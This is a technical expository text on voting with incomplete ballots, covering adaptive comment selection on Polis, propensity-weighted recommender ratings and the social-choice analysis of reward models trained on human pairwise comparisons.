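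The adaptive algorithm in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* tries to improve a score known as proportional approval voting. A participant contributes 1 point for the first comment on the list that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the score is the average over all participants. Another comment for someone who already has several is therefore worth less than a first comment for someone who has none. The algorithm works as follows:

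1. Start with any k comments as the current list.
2. Ask queries that each contain the whole list and t−k other comments, until every comment has appeared.
3. Find the comment that would raise the score most if added. If it would add less than 1/k, stop.
4. Otherwise add it, remove the comment whose loss lowers the score least, and return to step 2.

In the example with ten participants, the list W, X, Y scores 1.1. Adding Z would raise the score by 0.4, which is more than 1/3. Removing Y then lowers the score by only 0.2, because Y is the third comment for each of its supporters. The new list W, X, Z scores 1.3. Putting Y back would add only 0.2, so the algorithm stops.

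The stopping rule guarantees justified representation. If a group of n/k participants all approved the same comment but approved nothing on the list, adding that comment would give each of them a full point and raise the average by at least 1/k, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

The procedure also has to stop. After step 4 adds a comment, the list briefly has k+1. The amounts by which removing each one would lower the score add up to at most 1, because a participant with j approved comments would lose 1/j for each of them. If removing the new comment would lower the score by at least 1/k, then removing one of the others would lower it by at most (1 − 1/k)/k. Each swap therefore raises the score by at least 1/k². The score can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows like log k, so there are at most order k² log k swaps. Each swap takes order m queries for a fixed t above k, so the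 total is at most order m·k²·log k. With 1,000 comments, eight places and twenty comments per query, the limit is about 14,400 exact queries.

An adaptive questionnaire helps because the organiser needs to test other comments only alongside the current list, whereas a fixed one would have to cover every list that might arise. The answers show how popular each comment is and whether the people who support it already agree with something on the list.

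On a real site, each query goes to one random visitor, so the organiser has to repeat it many times. This raises the bound to order m·k⁶·log k·log m visitors. In the example with 1,000 comments, a 95% probability of success requires about 670 billion people under this bound. If the guarantee applies only to groups twice as large, the bound is still 670 million. It is fair to call the dependence on m efficient, but no platform could use the guarantee as it stands.

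### What happened on Polis and Reddit data

Halpern and colleagues therefore built a version that needs fewer votes. It reuses old votes after each swap, shows promising comments more often and makes a swap as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They tested it on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants and 31 to 1,719 comments, choosing lists of 5, 7 and 10 comments. Each simulated participant voted on 20 comments.

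The measure of success was 1/k divided by the most that any further comment could add to the score. A value of 1 or more guarantees extended justified representation. The version that uses fewer votes reached 1 in 83% of cases and never fell below 0.75. Choosing the comments with the most approvals gave a value below 1 in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. A value below 1 doesn't prove that a list fails extended justified representation, since the measure is stricter than the definition.

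To simulate asking questions in a new order, Halpern and colleagues needed votes that participants had never cast, so they used a statistical model to predict them from the pattern of existing votes. Predicted votes are probably more regular than real ones, which may make the test overstate the algorithm's performance. But the researchers also made the test harder by removing comments with over 60% support.

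They also combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative. There were 608 voters and 2,135 comments, so twenty votes per person covered less than 1% of the comments. About a quarter of voters liked at most one of the ten most approved comments. With full information, the proportional method reduced this share to under 10%, and the version using only twenty votes per person came close.

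Some evidence suggests that participants notice the difference. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary chosen with a social choice method than by the Polis summary.

Using the adaptive algorithm on Polis would require giving it at least partial control over which comments people see. Its guarantee also doesn't cover comments that arrive after most people have left, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions.

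### Reaching as many people as possible

An organiser might want to choose a list of comments so that as many participants as possible agree with at least one. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) studies this goal. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but a greedy method gets close. It picks the comment with the most supporters, then repeatedly adds the one with the most supporters among participants who don't yet agree with anything on the list. The number of participants who agree with something on the resulting list is always at least 63% of the highest number possible. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP.

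A method that fixes its questions in advance needs on the order of m² answers to get close to this 63% guarantee. An adaptive version of the greedy method needs only on the order of m answers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

With exact answers, the greedy method also satisfies justified representation. If n/k people who approved the same comment were still uncovered at the end, that comment was available in every round, so each of the k comments chosen must have covered at least n/k new people. Together they would have covered everyone, including this group. For 1,000 comments, eight places and queries of twenty, the greedy method takes 496 exact queries, far below the limit of 14,400 for the proportional method. The extra queries let the proportional method protect larger groups. If half the participants approve the same four comments, the greedy method may include only one of them, while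 extended justified representation would require some member of that half to approve four of the eight chosen.

With random visitors, the algorithm again needs many votes. Its printed sample sizes imply that, in this example, about 160,000 visitors would each have to vote on twenty comments for a 95% chance of reaching at least 54% of the best coverage. (Lindeboom and colleagues give a total of 432,920 single answers, but those sample sizes imply over 3 million.) In tests on 18 Polis datasets, the methods needed only one set of twenty comments per participant to reach 85% to 95% of the coverage they achieved with complete votes. This fell to between 70% and 80% when 10% of the answers were wrong. These tests also relied on artificially completed votes.

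### If opinions lie on a line

Under stronger assumptions, the organiser can ask far fewer questions. Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, place all candidates on a line, as the single-peaked model does, and assume that each voter approves everything within one interval. The line has σ separate segments, each with its own group of voters, and the organiser knows the distribution of the intervals. The organiser may ask whether a voter approves a single candidate, or whether everything the voter approves lies between two points.

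The algorithm first guesses a list by giving each segment seats in proportion to its voters and spreading those seats evenly along the segment. It then checks the guess by asking each voter questions in binary searches. If the check fails, which is rare in a large electorate, it collects everyone's full preferences and computes a list from them. The final list always satisfies a form of proportional representation: if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve a candidate who is not on the list, then between them they approve at least ℓ candidates who are. The expected number of questions per voter grows like log(σk), however many candidates there are.

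This seems promising for parties on a political spectrum but less so for comments. In the Uber conversation, the main line of disagreement accounted for only 22% of the variation in votes. The interval question also takes more effort than it appears to, because a voter has to know what lies outside the two points before answering it.

### When the software's choices change the winner

Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or posts, also determine which items each user can judge. Unlike Polis, they usually choose items to suit the individual. Both select items unevenly, so simply averaging the answers can be misleading.

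This is the problem of uneven pairings from the section on random subsets, and it can put the wrong candidate ahead. In the ten-voter election, B should lead A on the Borda count, with an average win rate of 65% to A's 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% of its comparisons with C. If the software compares B with A 90% of the time and with C 10% of the time, B's average falls to 45%, below A's 60%.

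Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of appearing corrects the bias. Each comparison of B with A then counts 1/0.9, and each comparison with C counts 1/0.1, nine times as much. A and C again have equal influence on B's expected win rate, which returns to 65%. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommender systems.

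Showing items to users according to their tastes also distorts the ratings of single items. Suppose 20 of 100 users would give a horror film five stars and 80 would give it one, for a true average of 1.8. If the system shows it to 90% of the fans and 5% of the others, it collects about 18 fives and 4 ones, an average of 4.3. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the user's chance of being shown the film makes the 18 fives count as 20 and the 4 ones count as 80, which brings the average back to 1.8.

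In an experiment based on MovieLens film ratings, Schnabel and colleagues hid about 95% of the ratings, revealing low ones less often. They then compared two sets of predictions, one that wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films and another that gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first set had a larger average error, 0.102 against 0.026, but looked much better when judged only by the visible ratings, at 0.011 against 0.173. Weighting recovered the true errors almost exactly, but Schnabel and colleagues knew each rating's chance of being revealed because they had set it themselves.

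### When weighting fails

Weighting the answers can't make up for ones that had no chance of being collected. If B is never compared with C, B's win rate could be anything from 20% to 70%, and the organiser can't tell whether it is higher than A's 60%.

Small chances also make the estimate noisy. With 1,000 comparisons of B, 90% of them against A, the standard error of the weighted win rate is about 4.4 percentage points, nearly as large as B's true lead over A. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of answers lowers this to about 2.2 points but adds a small bias. With only two opponents, the earlier remedy of estimating each pair separately and giving both equal weight lowers it further, to 1.7 points, but that isn't possible for a thousand items with few answers per pair.

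The chances may be wrong. A platform that assigns items knows these chances, but researchers have to estimate them when users choose what to watch. If the organiser in the horror film example believes that 10% of the other users saw the film when only 5% did, the weighted average comes out at 2.3 instead of 1.8. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) identifies poorly calibrated estimates as a common source of error in these corrections.

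The chance that a person rates a given item also changes over time, because their ratings affect what the system shows them later. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) found this feedback in data from MovieLens and the book site Goodreads, and used each user's sequence of ratings to estimate the changing chances. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) also works on this problem, and warns against treating items a user never saw as items they disliked.

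Polis has an advantage over most recommender systems because its formula for choosing comments doesn't depend on the individual participant's opinions. At any moment, the people who receive a comment are roughly a random sample of those present who haven't voted on it. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any accepted comment may appear to any participant at any time. But participants can see comments written after they leave only if they return, and Gelauff found that only about 8.5% came back for a second session. If taxi drivers take part only on the first day and Uber drivers only on the third, weighting can't show what the taxi drivers would have thought of the third day's comments. Polis exports also leave out the probability that a participant would be shown a given comment when they saw it, so analysts have to reconstruct these probabilities. Gelauff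 recommends that platforms record them.

Justified representation depends on how often the same person agrees with several comments, so correct averages for each comment are not enough. Estimating this means weighting by the chance that one person saw all of those comments. If each person sees a random 20 of 2,000 comments, the chance that a given person sees two particular comments is about 1 in 10,500. In a conversation with 600 people, probably nobody has voted on both. Even if the organiser knows the weights exactly, there may be no votes to apply them to, which is another reason to show people the current list alongside new comments.

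### What platforms use and what researchers propose

Several platforms already reward approval from different groups of users. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists Facebook's comment ranking, X's selection of user-written fact checks, and the discussion platforms Polis and Remesh as examples. News organisations including the *New York Times* have used Google's Perspective classifiers to filter or rank comments by civility. None of these methods guarantees justified representation.

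Revel and colleagues propose adding justified representation as a constraint. The platform would keep its existing score, such as one for civility or engagement, and choose the highest-scoring list that satisfies the constraint. In their illustration with six users and three places, choosing the comments with the most support across two political groups leaves four users without a comment they approve of. In tests on Remesh discussions of campus protests, the constraint gave more users a comment they approved of, with little loss in the other scores. Their theory suggests that the loss is usually small when opinions fall into a few clusters.

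*Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback* (2026) chooses items for a group by combining collaborative filtering, which predicts missing ratings from those of similar users, with a version of the Borda count. This fills the gaps in the ballots, but the result then depends partly on predicted ratings. Halpern and colleagues considered filling in missing votes this way and thought it unlikely to provide worst-case guarantees.

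In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) address two further problems. People use rating scales differently, and an item with few ratings is easy to manipulate. Adjusting each person's scale separately doesn't work when people rate different items. If one critic reviews only good films and another only bad ones, separate adjustment makes the best of the bad films look as good as the best of the good ones. Their algorithm, Mehestan, compares people through items that both have rated, and limits how far any one person can move an item's score. One of its components chooses the score z that minimises z²/(2L) plus the total distance between z and the ratings, so each rating can move the result by at most L. With L = 0.1, ten fake accounts can shift a score by no more than 1, whatever they enter. Honest ratings also have little effect while an item has few of them, so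 an item with five ratings of 3 scores only 0.5.

Some systems that use voting rules don't let users vote. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) describes a design by Aird and colleagues for a peer-to-peer lending platform, in which software agents help choose the recommendations. Each agent represents a fairness concern, such as giving enough exposure to loans for a particular demographic group. The agents can score every loan, so their ballots needn't be sparse, but the result aggregates the designers' fairness criteria rather than the preferences of the site's users.

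## Training language models on people's comparisons of two answers

A chatbot could give a practically unlimited number of answers to any question, so nobody can rank them all. Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ask people to compare two at a time. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one.
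2. The developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, to a large number of these choices.
3. They train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Step 2 usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer an answer with reward r to one with reward s with probability σ(r − s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If two answers have equal rewards, people prefer each with probability 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it with probability of about 73%. This is the Plackett–Luce model restricted to pairs, where an answer with reward r has strength e^r.

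Each prompt is like an election in which the answers are the candidates and the annotators are the voters. The procedure that fits a reward to the annotators' comparisons is the voting rule, though developers usually describe it as a statistical method. The statistical description assumes that all annotators perceive the same underlying quality and disagree only by mistake, which is reasonable for a question with a correct answer. When people want different things from an answer, fitting a single reward also determines how their disagreement is resolved.

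### How developers collect the comparisons

For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI released in 2022, annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of five answers became ten pairs. When many people rank the same answers, splitting the rankings loses the information about how often each answer comes first. Splitting loses less when only one annotator ranks each set, because a single ranking can't show what share of people prefer each answer.

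According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, developers now typically ask people to choose between two answers. They also use demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model compares the answers, guided by a written list of principles. When several annotators have compared the same two answers, many developers keep only the majority's choice and treat the other choices as noise.

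### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards rank the answers by their Borda scores if every pair of answers appears equally often and each answer can have any reward, independent of the others.

If a share p of annotators prefer A to B, this pair contributes a penalty of

−p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A),

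and the fitting procedure chooses the rewards that make the total penalty as small as possible. As r_A rises, this term changes at the rate σ(r_A − r_B) − p, which is the predicted share minus the observed share. At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all of A's opponents. The fitted rewards therefore give each answer exactly as many predicted wins as it has observed wins.

An answer with a higher reward r has more predicted wins, because σ(r − s) increases with r whatever the opponent's reward s. It therefore has more observed wins too, and an answer's Borda score is its number of wins against all opponents.

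In the ten-voter election, the fitted rewards are 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C:

| Comparison | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46.4% |
| A over C | 60% | 73.6% |
| B over C | 90% | 76.4% |

The model predicts the wrong share for every pair, but each answer's predicted shares add up to the same total as its observed shares. For A, both totals are 120%. B gets the highest reward, although six of the ten voters prefer A to B.

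Training can turn this small lead into a large one. If λ is the weight of the penalty in step 3, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often, then with λ = 1 the trained model gives B 46% of the time and A 40%. With λ = 0.1, it gives B 81% of the time and A 19%.

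Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair, which looks like data cleaning, changes the voting rule and the winner. A then counts as winning all its comparisons and B as winning only those against C, so the rewards follow the Copeland rule and A comes first. The developers also need a small penalty on large rewards, because the rewards would otherwise grow without limit.

Whether B is a bad choice depends on how strongly people feel, which their comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with the same three pairwise shares. In it, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, so the reward model ranks B first even though its average value is less than half of A's. If A's supporters valued it at only 3.1, everyone's comparisons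 would stay the same, but A's average would fall to 1.86 and B would be the best answer.

Borda tends to choose answers that most people find acceptable. This protects people from answers they would strongly dislike, but critics object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

### When the disagreement is between two instructions

Annotators can also disagree because they received different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers had a language model relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the type of prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion applied.

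They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs. The model trained only on harmlessness did so in 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs.

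Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of the range reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement was still detectable in the data, but pooling everyone's comparisons into a single score had hidden it.

### Which voting rules the comparisons can support

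Developers can use rules other than the Borda count by training a model to predict the share of people who prefer one answer to another, then applying any rule that needs only these shares, such as Copeland or Minimax. But Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz proved that pairwise shares don't determine the plurality or STV winner.

The first group of 23 voters below comes from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). The second group has the same pairwise totals.

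| Ranking | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 |

In both groups, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Ranked pairs, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle, elects B. STV elects A in the first group and B in the second. A developer with unlimited pairwise comparisons could apply Borda or ranked pairs but couldn't tell which answer STV would choose.

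### Is it a loss to give up plurality and STV?

Losing plurality probably matters little, because it suffers from vote-splitting and language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, 52% of whom prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each floor may get 26% of the first-place votes, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

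STV handles copies much better, because a copy's supporters transfer their votes to the original when the copy is eliminated. The Borda count doesn't have this protection. Suppose the model in the ten-voter example writes A in three wordings, and the voters are evenly divided between any two of them. Each version of A now has 22 wins and B has 21, so A overtakes B only because the model paraphrased it.

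Developers can fix this with the same kind of data. Ranked pairs needs only pairwise majorities and isn't affected by exact copies. Halpern and colleagues' survey also describes a correction to the Bradley–Terry method that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are. Someone still has to decide how to measure similarity, and that choice determines which answers count as versions of one another.

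Losing information about people's first choices is harder to make up for. As shown earlier, half the population can have the same favourite while every pairwise comparison is tied. This may not matter to a company that wants one broadly acceptable default answer, but it matters more to one that would offer different versions of a chatbot to different groups, since pairwise totals may not reveal that the groups exist.

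### When rewards depend on an answer's features

A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text instead of setting each answer's reward independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a neural network.

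They asked whether the rewards meet two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a single ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, then the rewards produce it too.

The Bradley–Terry method, like the Borda count, satisfies Pareto optimality when each answer has an independent reward. Ge and colleagues proved that it can violate both conditions when rewards are weighted sums of the answers' features, even if everyone submits a complete ranking and every voter's own preferences are a weighted sum of the same features. The result covers a wide class of similar fitting methods. Their example uses six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*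 that four are enough.

In one example, four answers each have two numerical features. Two-thirds of the voters value an answer at its first feature plus twice its second, and the other third value it at the negative of its first feature.

| Answer | Features | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
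| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Every voter prefers D to C, but the reward model gives C the higher score. The model also violates majority consistency, because the majority ranking is A, B, D, C and the weights 1 and 2 would produce that ranking.

The best-fitting weights are about 0.33 and 0.21, and they depend mostly on comparisons that involve A or B, whose features differ greatly from those of the other answers. C and D are so similar that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the penalty. The gap between their rewards is tiny, but the same weights apply to every answer. An answer with features (−1, 1) would be a full point better than C for every voter, but its reward would be −0.12, so training would push the language model away from it.

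Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the rewards to majority choices instead of individual ones. This guarantees majority consistency, but they proved that any rule based only on majorities can violate Pareto optimality when rewards are weighted sums. They then constructed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It chooses among the rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It puts the answer with the most head-to-head wins first if possible, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule doesn't need complete rankings, only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous preferences, though a sample can't prove that a whole population is unanimous.

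Pareto optimality can fail even with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. Their polynomial counterexample uses eight answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs do not show that such failures are common, and a large network trained in full is much more flexible than the models they cover.

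They also looked for comparison data that would prevent these failures. With weighted sums, Pareto optimality holds in an idealised case where the differences between the compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, but majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach, with an algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry method on both synthetic and real preferences.

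Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the Pareto failure matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, than when they are a large group of annotators, who rarely all agree. With principles as voters, one answer could be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another and still receive a lower reward.

### How much satisfaction can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best average satisfaction. It assumes each person values each answer between 0 and 1, instead of placing people and answers in a space as metric distortion does. A person picks an answer worth u to them over one worth v with probability σ(β(u − v)), where β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With β = 10, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the first 73% of the time. Distortion is the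 highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many answers. For β = 10 this is about 5. To see why, suppose 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. A's supporters almost always choose it. The rest choose against it only 52.5% of the time, because they barely care. Every comparison therefore splits almost exactly 50–50, and a tiny adjustment makes the split exact. A's average value is 0.048, five times that of any other answer, but nothing in the results distinguishes A from the rest.

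For the Borda count, the paper proved an upper bound that is the square of this expression, or 25 when β = 10. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduced the bound to twice the expression, or 10, and showed that the new bound also holds for Copeland. Neither bound depends on the number of answers. With 1,000 answers and β = 10, plurality's distortion can be as high as about 499, which strengthens the case that losing plurality does little harm. Alipour and Goyal's results don't cover STV.

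A lottery achieves the lowest possible distortion. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers set up a game between two versions of the language model instead of using a single reward. Each version writes an answer, and its payoff depends on the share of people who prefer that answer. The developers look for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the strategy always gives that answer, so it would choose A in the ten-voter election. For the 23 voters above, it gives B 7 times in 11, A 3 times and C, the Borda winner, only once. Choosing by lot is more natural for a chatbot than for a town council because language models already choose their words partly at random.

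The results above ignore the penalty for moving away from the original model. When *Distortion of AI Alignment* limits how far training can move the model, the lottery keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Take three answers and β = 10. Of every 10,000 people, 9,997 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The other three value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Suppose C appears in comparisons 20,000 times as often as A or B does. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which both almost always lose. B wins slightly more of these than A does, because of the three people who value only B, so B gets a higher reward.

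This does no harm if the trained model can answer C. But if the original model almost never gives that answer and training can't move it far, the choice is between A and B, and RLHF picks B, whose average value is less than 1/300 of A's. The proof relies on the compared answers being very different from those the original model would write. The paper leaves open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

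The order of rewards can depend even more on how the developers choose the pairs. If they don't draw the two answers independently, RLHF's distortion may have no upper limit even for a fixed β. The paper raises this concern about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

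The finite bounds depend on people choosing more consistently when their preferences are stronger. If everyone always picked the answer they valued more, however slightly, β would be infinite and the bounds would guarantee nothing.

### Should social choice guide alignment?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that since RLHF already aggregates people's preferences, developers should choose the voting rule deliberately, and also decide who gives feedback and what to ask. They expect this to make the results fairer, catch mistakes that a narrow group would miss, and make people more willing to accept the system.

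One of their proposals is to have a small jury rank the same set of answers to each prompt. An explicit voting rule would combine the rankings, and the developers would train the reward model on the result. With a shortlist of five answers, the rule could be STV, because every juror would see every answer. However, each prompt would need several people, and each person would have more to read.

The question annotators answer limits which voting rules can be used. A company that collects only separate pairwise choices has ruled out plurality and STV before anyone discusses which rule would be fair. Slightly more detailed questions can reveal much more. The survey by Halpern and colleagues cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, asking people for the best of three answers identifies nearly everything about how preferences are distributed. It also mentions that the time people take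 to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

There are good reasons to doubt how much voting theory can help. Where annotators mostly agree and differ only through random error, the statistical view is correct and the choice of rule matters little. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the rewards rank answers by average value if the variation in people's values is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. A language model may also lack the good properties of the reward model it was trained on. Ge and colleagues present their work as a way to compare methods and don't claim that their rule would train a better chatbot.

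People might also misreport their preferences. If two of the voters who rank the answers A, B, C in the ten-voter election said that they preferred C to B, B would lose two Borda points and A would win by 12 to 11. Ordinary annotators have little reason to do this, but members of the public invited to shape a chatbot's political answers might.

Researchers also have no agreed way to choose among the voting rules. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose splitting the voters randomly into two groups and using the rule whose results differ least between the two groups. This would make a chatbot's behaviour depend less on which people happened to be annotators. But a rule can give stable results and still treat a minority badly, so stability seems better suited to choosing among rules that people already consider fair.

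A more basic objection is that comparing individual answers may not show how a person wants the system to behave overall. Flanigan and Si (2026) examine this problem for a single person in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions, such as wanting a chatbot's answers to political questions to favour each side about equally often. Whether someone with this priority prefers a particular answer depends on what the chatbot says elsewhere, which a comparison of two answers leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from such comparisons, however many the person makes, so no voting rule that uses only these comparisons can recover those priorities.

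Flanigan and Si also worry that a forced choice can hide a conflict within one person. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may be unable to decide between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and may pick almost arbitrarily. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Annotation software could easily add an "I can't decide" button like the one on All Our Ideas. Learning people's priorities for the chatbot's overall behaviour would require a different kind of question, and Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state those priorities directly.

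## What a second comparison from the same person adds

Developers often collect people's comparisons without recording who made them, so if somebody answers twice, the dataset doesn't link the two answers. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues worked out how much is lost without that link. In their model, each person makes only one or two comparisons, and there may be infinitely many candidates.

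Each voter values an answer at a weighted sum of its d numerical features. Each voter's weights form a vector of length 1, so voters differ only in the direction of their vectors.

A question can also be represented as a direction, the difference between the two answers' features. A voter with weights θ prefers an answer with features φ to one with features ψ when θ · (φ − ψ) is positive, which means that the angle between θ and φ − ψ is less than 90 degrees. The organiser therefore doesn't have to list the candidates and only needs to find two that differ in the direction they want to ask about.

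### Finding the average voter

Because values are weighted sums, an answer's average value is the value the average voter would give it. If 60% of voters have weights (1, 0) and 40% have weights (0, 1), the average voter has weights (0.6, 0.4). An answer with features (2, 3) has an average value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

To estimate the average voter, the organiser asks each person about one random direction and reverses it if they prefer the other answer, so each person contributes a direction they favour. With two features, the directions a voter favours fill a half-circle centred on the voter's arrow. Their sideways parts cancel, so their average points the same way as the arrow but has length only 2/π, or about 0.64. With ten features the length is about 0.26. For a given number of features, this length is the same for every voter, so the organiser can average all the contributions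 and divide by it.

The number of people needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the error in the estimate of the average voter. It does not depend on the number of candidates. For a typical error of 0.05, about 6,000 people are enough with ten features and about 630,000 with a thousand. Ge and colleagues' estimator ignores the "no" answers, which roughly doubles these figures.

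### Two populations that look the same

Suppose the first feature measures how blunt an answer is and the second measures how long it is. In one population, voters are spread evenly around the circle. In the other, half the voters are close to the direction halfway between "blunt" and "long", and the other half have exactly opposite preferences, so they like gentle, short answers.

In both populations every voter has an opposite, and two opposite voters always disagree. Every comparison therefore splits 50–50 in both, whatever its direction. But if each person answers two questions, one between a blunt and a gentle answer of the same length and one between a long and a short answer of the same bluntness, the results differ:

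| Population | Blunt and long | Blunt and short | Gentle and long | Gentle and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two opposite camps | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If the organiser loses track of who gave which answer, only the totals remain, and these are 50% for every option in both rows.

One pair of questions can't reveal every division. If the camps differed only over bluntness, with each camp evenly split on length, the second row would be the same as the first. The organiser therefore has to ask different people about different pairs of directions.

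### Why two comparisons are enough

Knowing which two answers came from the same person helps distinguish the two camps from the even population. A person's first answer gives a very noisy estimate of their weight on bluntness, and their second gives a very noisy estimate of their weight on length. Averaged over many people, the product of the two estimates is the average product of the weights, which is 1/2 for the two camps and 0 for the even population. If the two answers came from different people, the average would be the product of the two average weights, which is 0 for both populations.

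These averages are called moments. The first moment is the average voter, the second consists of the averages of all products of two weights, and so on. The second moment is enough to calculate how much people disagree about any answer. For an answer with features (φ₁, φ₂), the average squared value is

φ₁² × avg(θ₁²) + 2φ₁φ₂ × avg(θ₁θ₂) + φ₂² × avg(θ₂²),

and subtracting the square of the average value gives the variance.

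By the same reasoning, k comparisons per person determine the kth moment. Ge and colleagues also proved that two comparisons per person are enough to determine every moment, and therefore the whole distribution of voters.

Single comparisons are enough to measure how much more common each kind of voter is than its opposite. Suppose 60% of voters are in the blunt-and-long camp and 40% are in the opposite one. Single comparisons would give the same results if 20% were in the first camp and the other 80% were spread evenly, because the first camp would still exceed its opposite by 20 points. This excess determines the odd moments (first, third and so on). A second answer from the same person makes it possible to estimate the even moments too, because each is the average of a product of two odd-degree factors (for instance, θ₁⁴ is θ₁³ × θ₁), and each answer can estimate one factor.

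Someone who knows the whole distribution can work out how the population would rank any list of answers, and so find the winner under any voting rule, including plurality and STV. The earlier impossibility results don't rule this out, because the organiser can also ask about answers that aren't on the list, in every direction.

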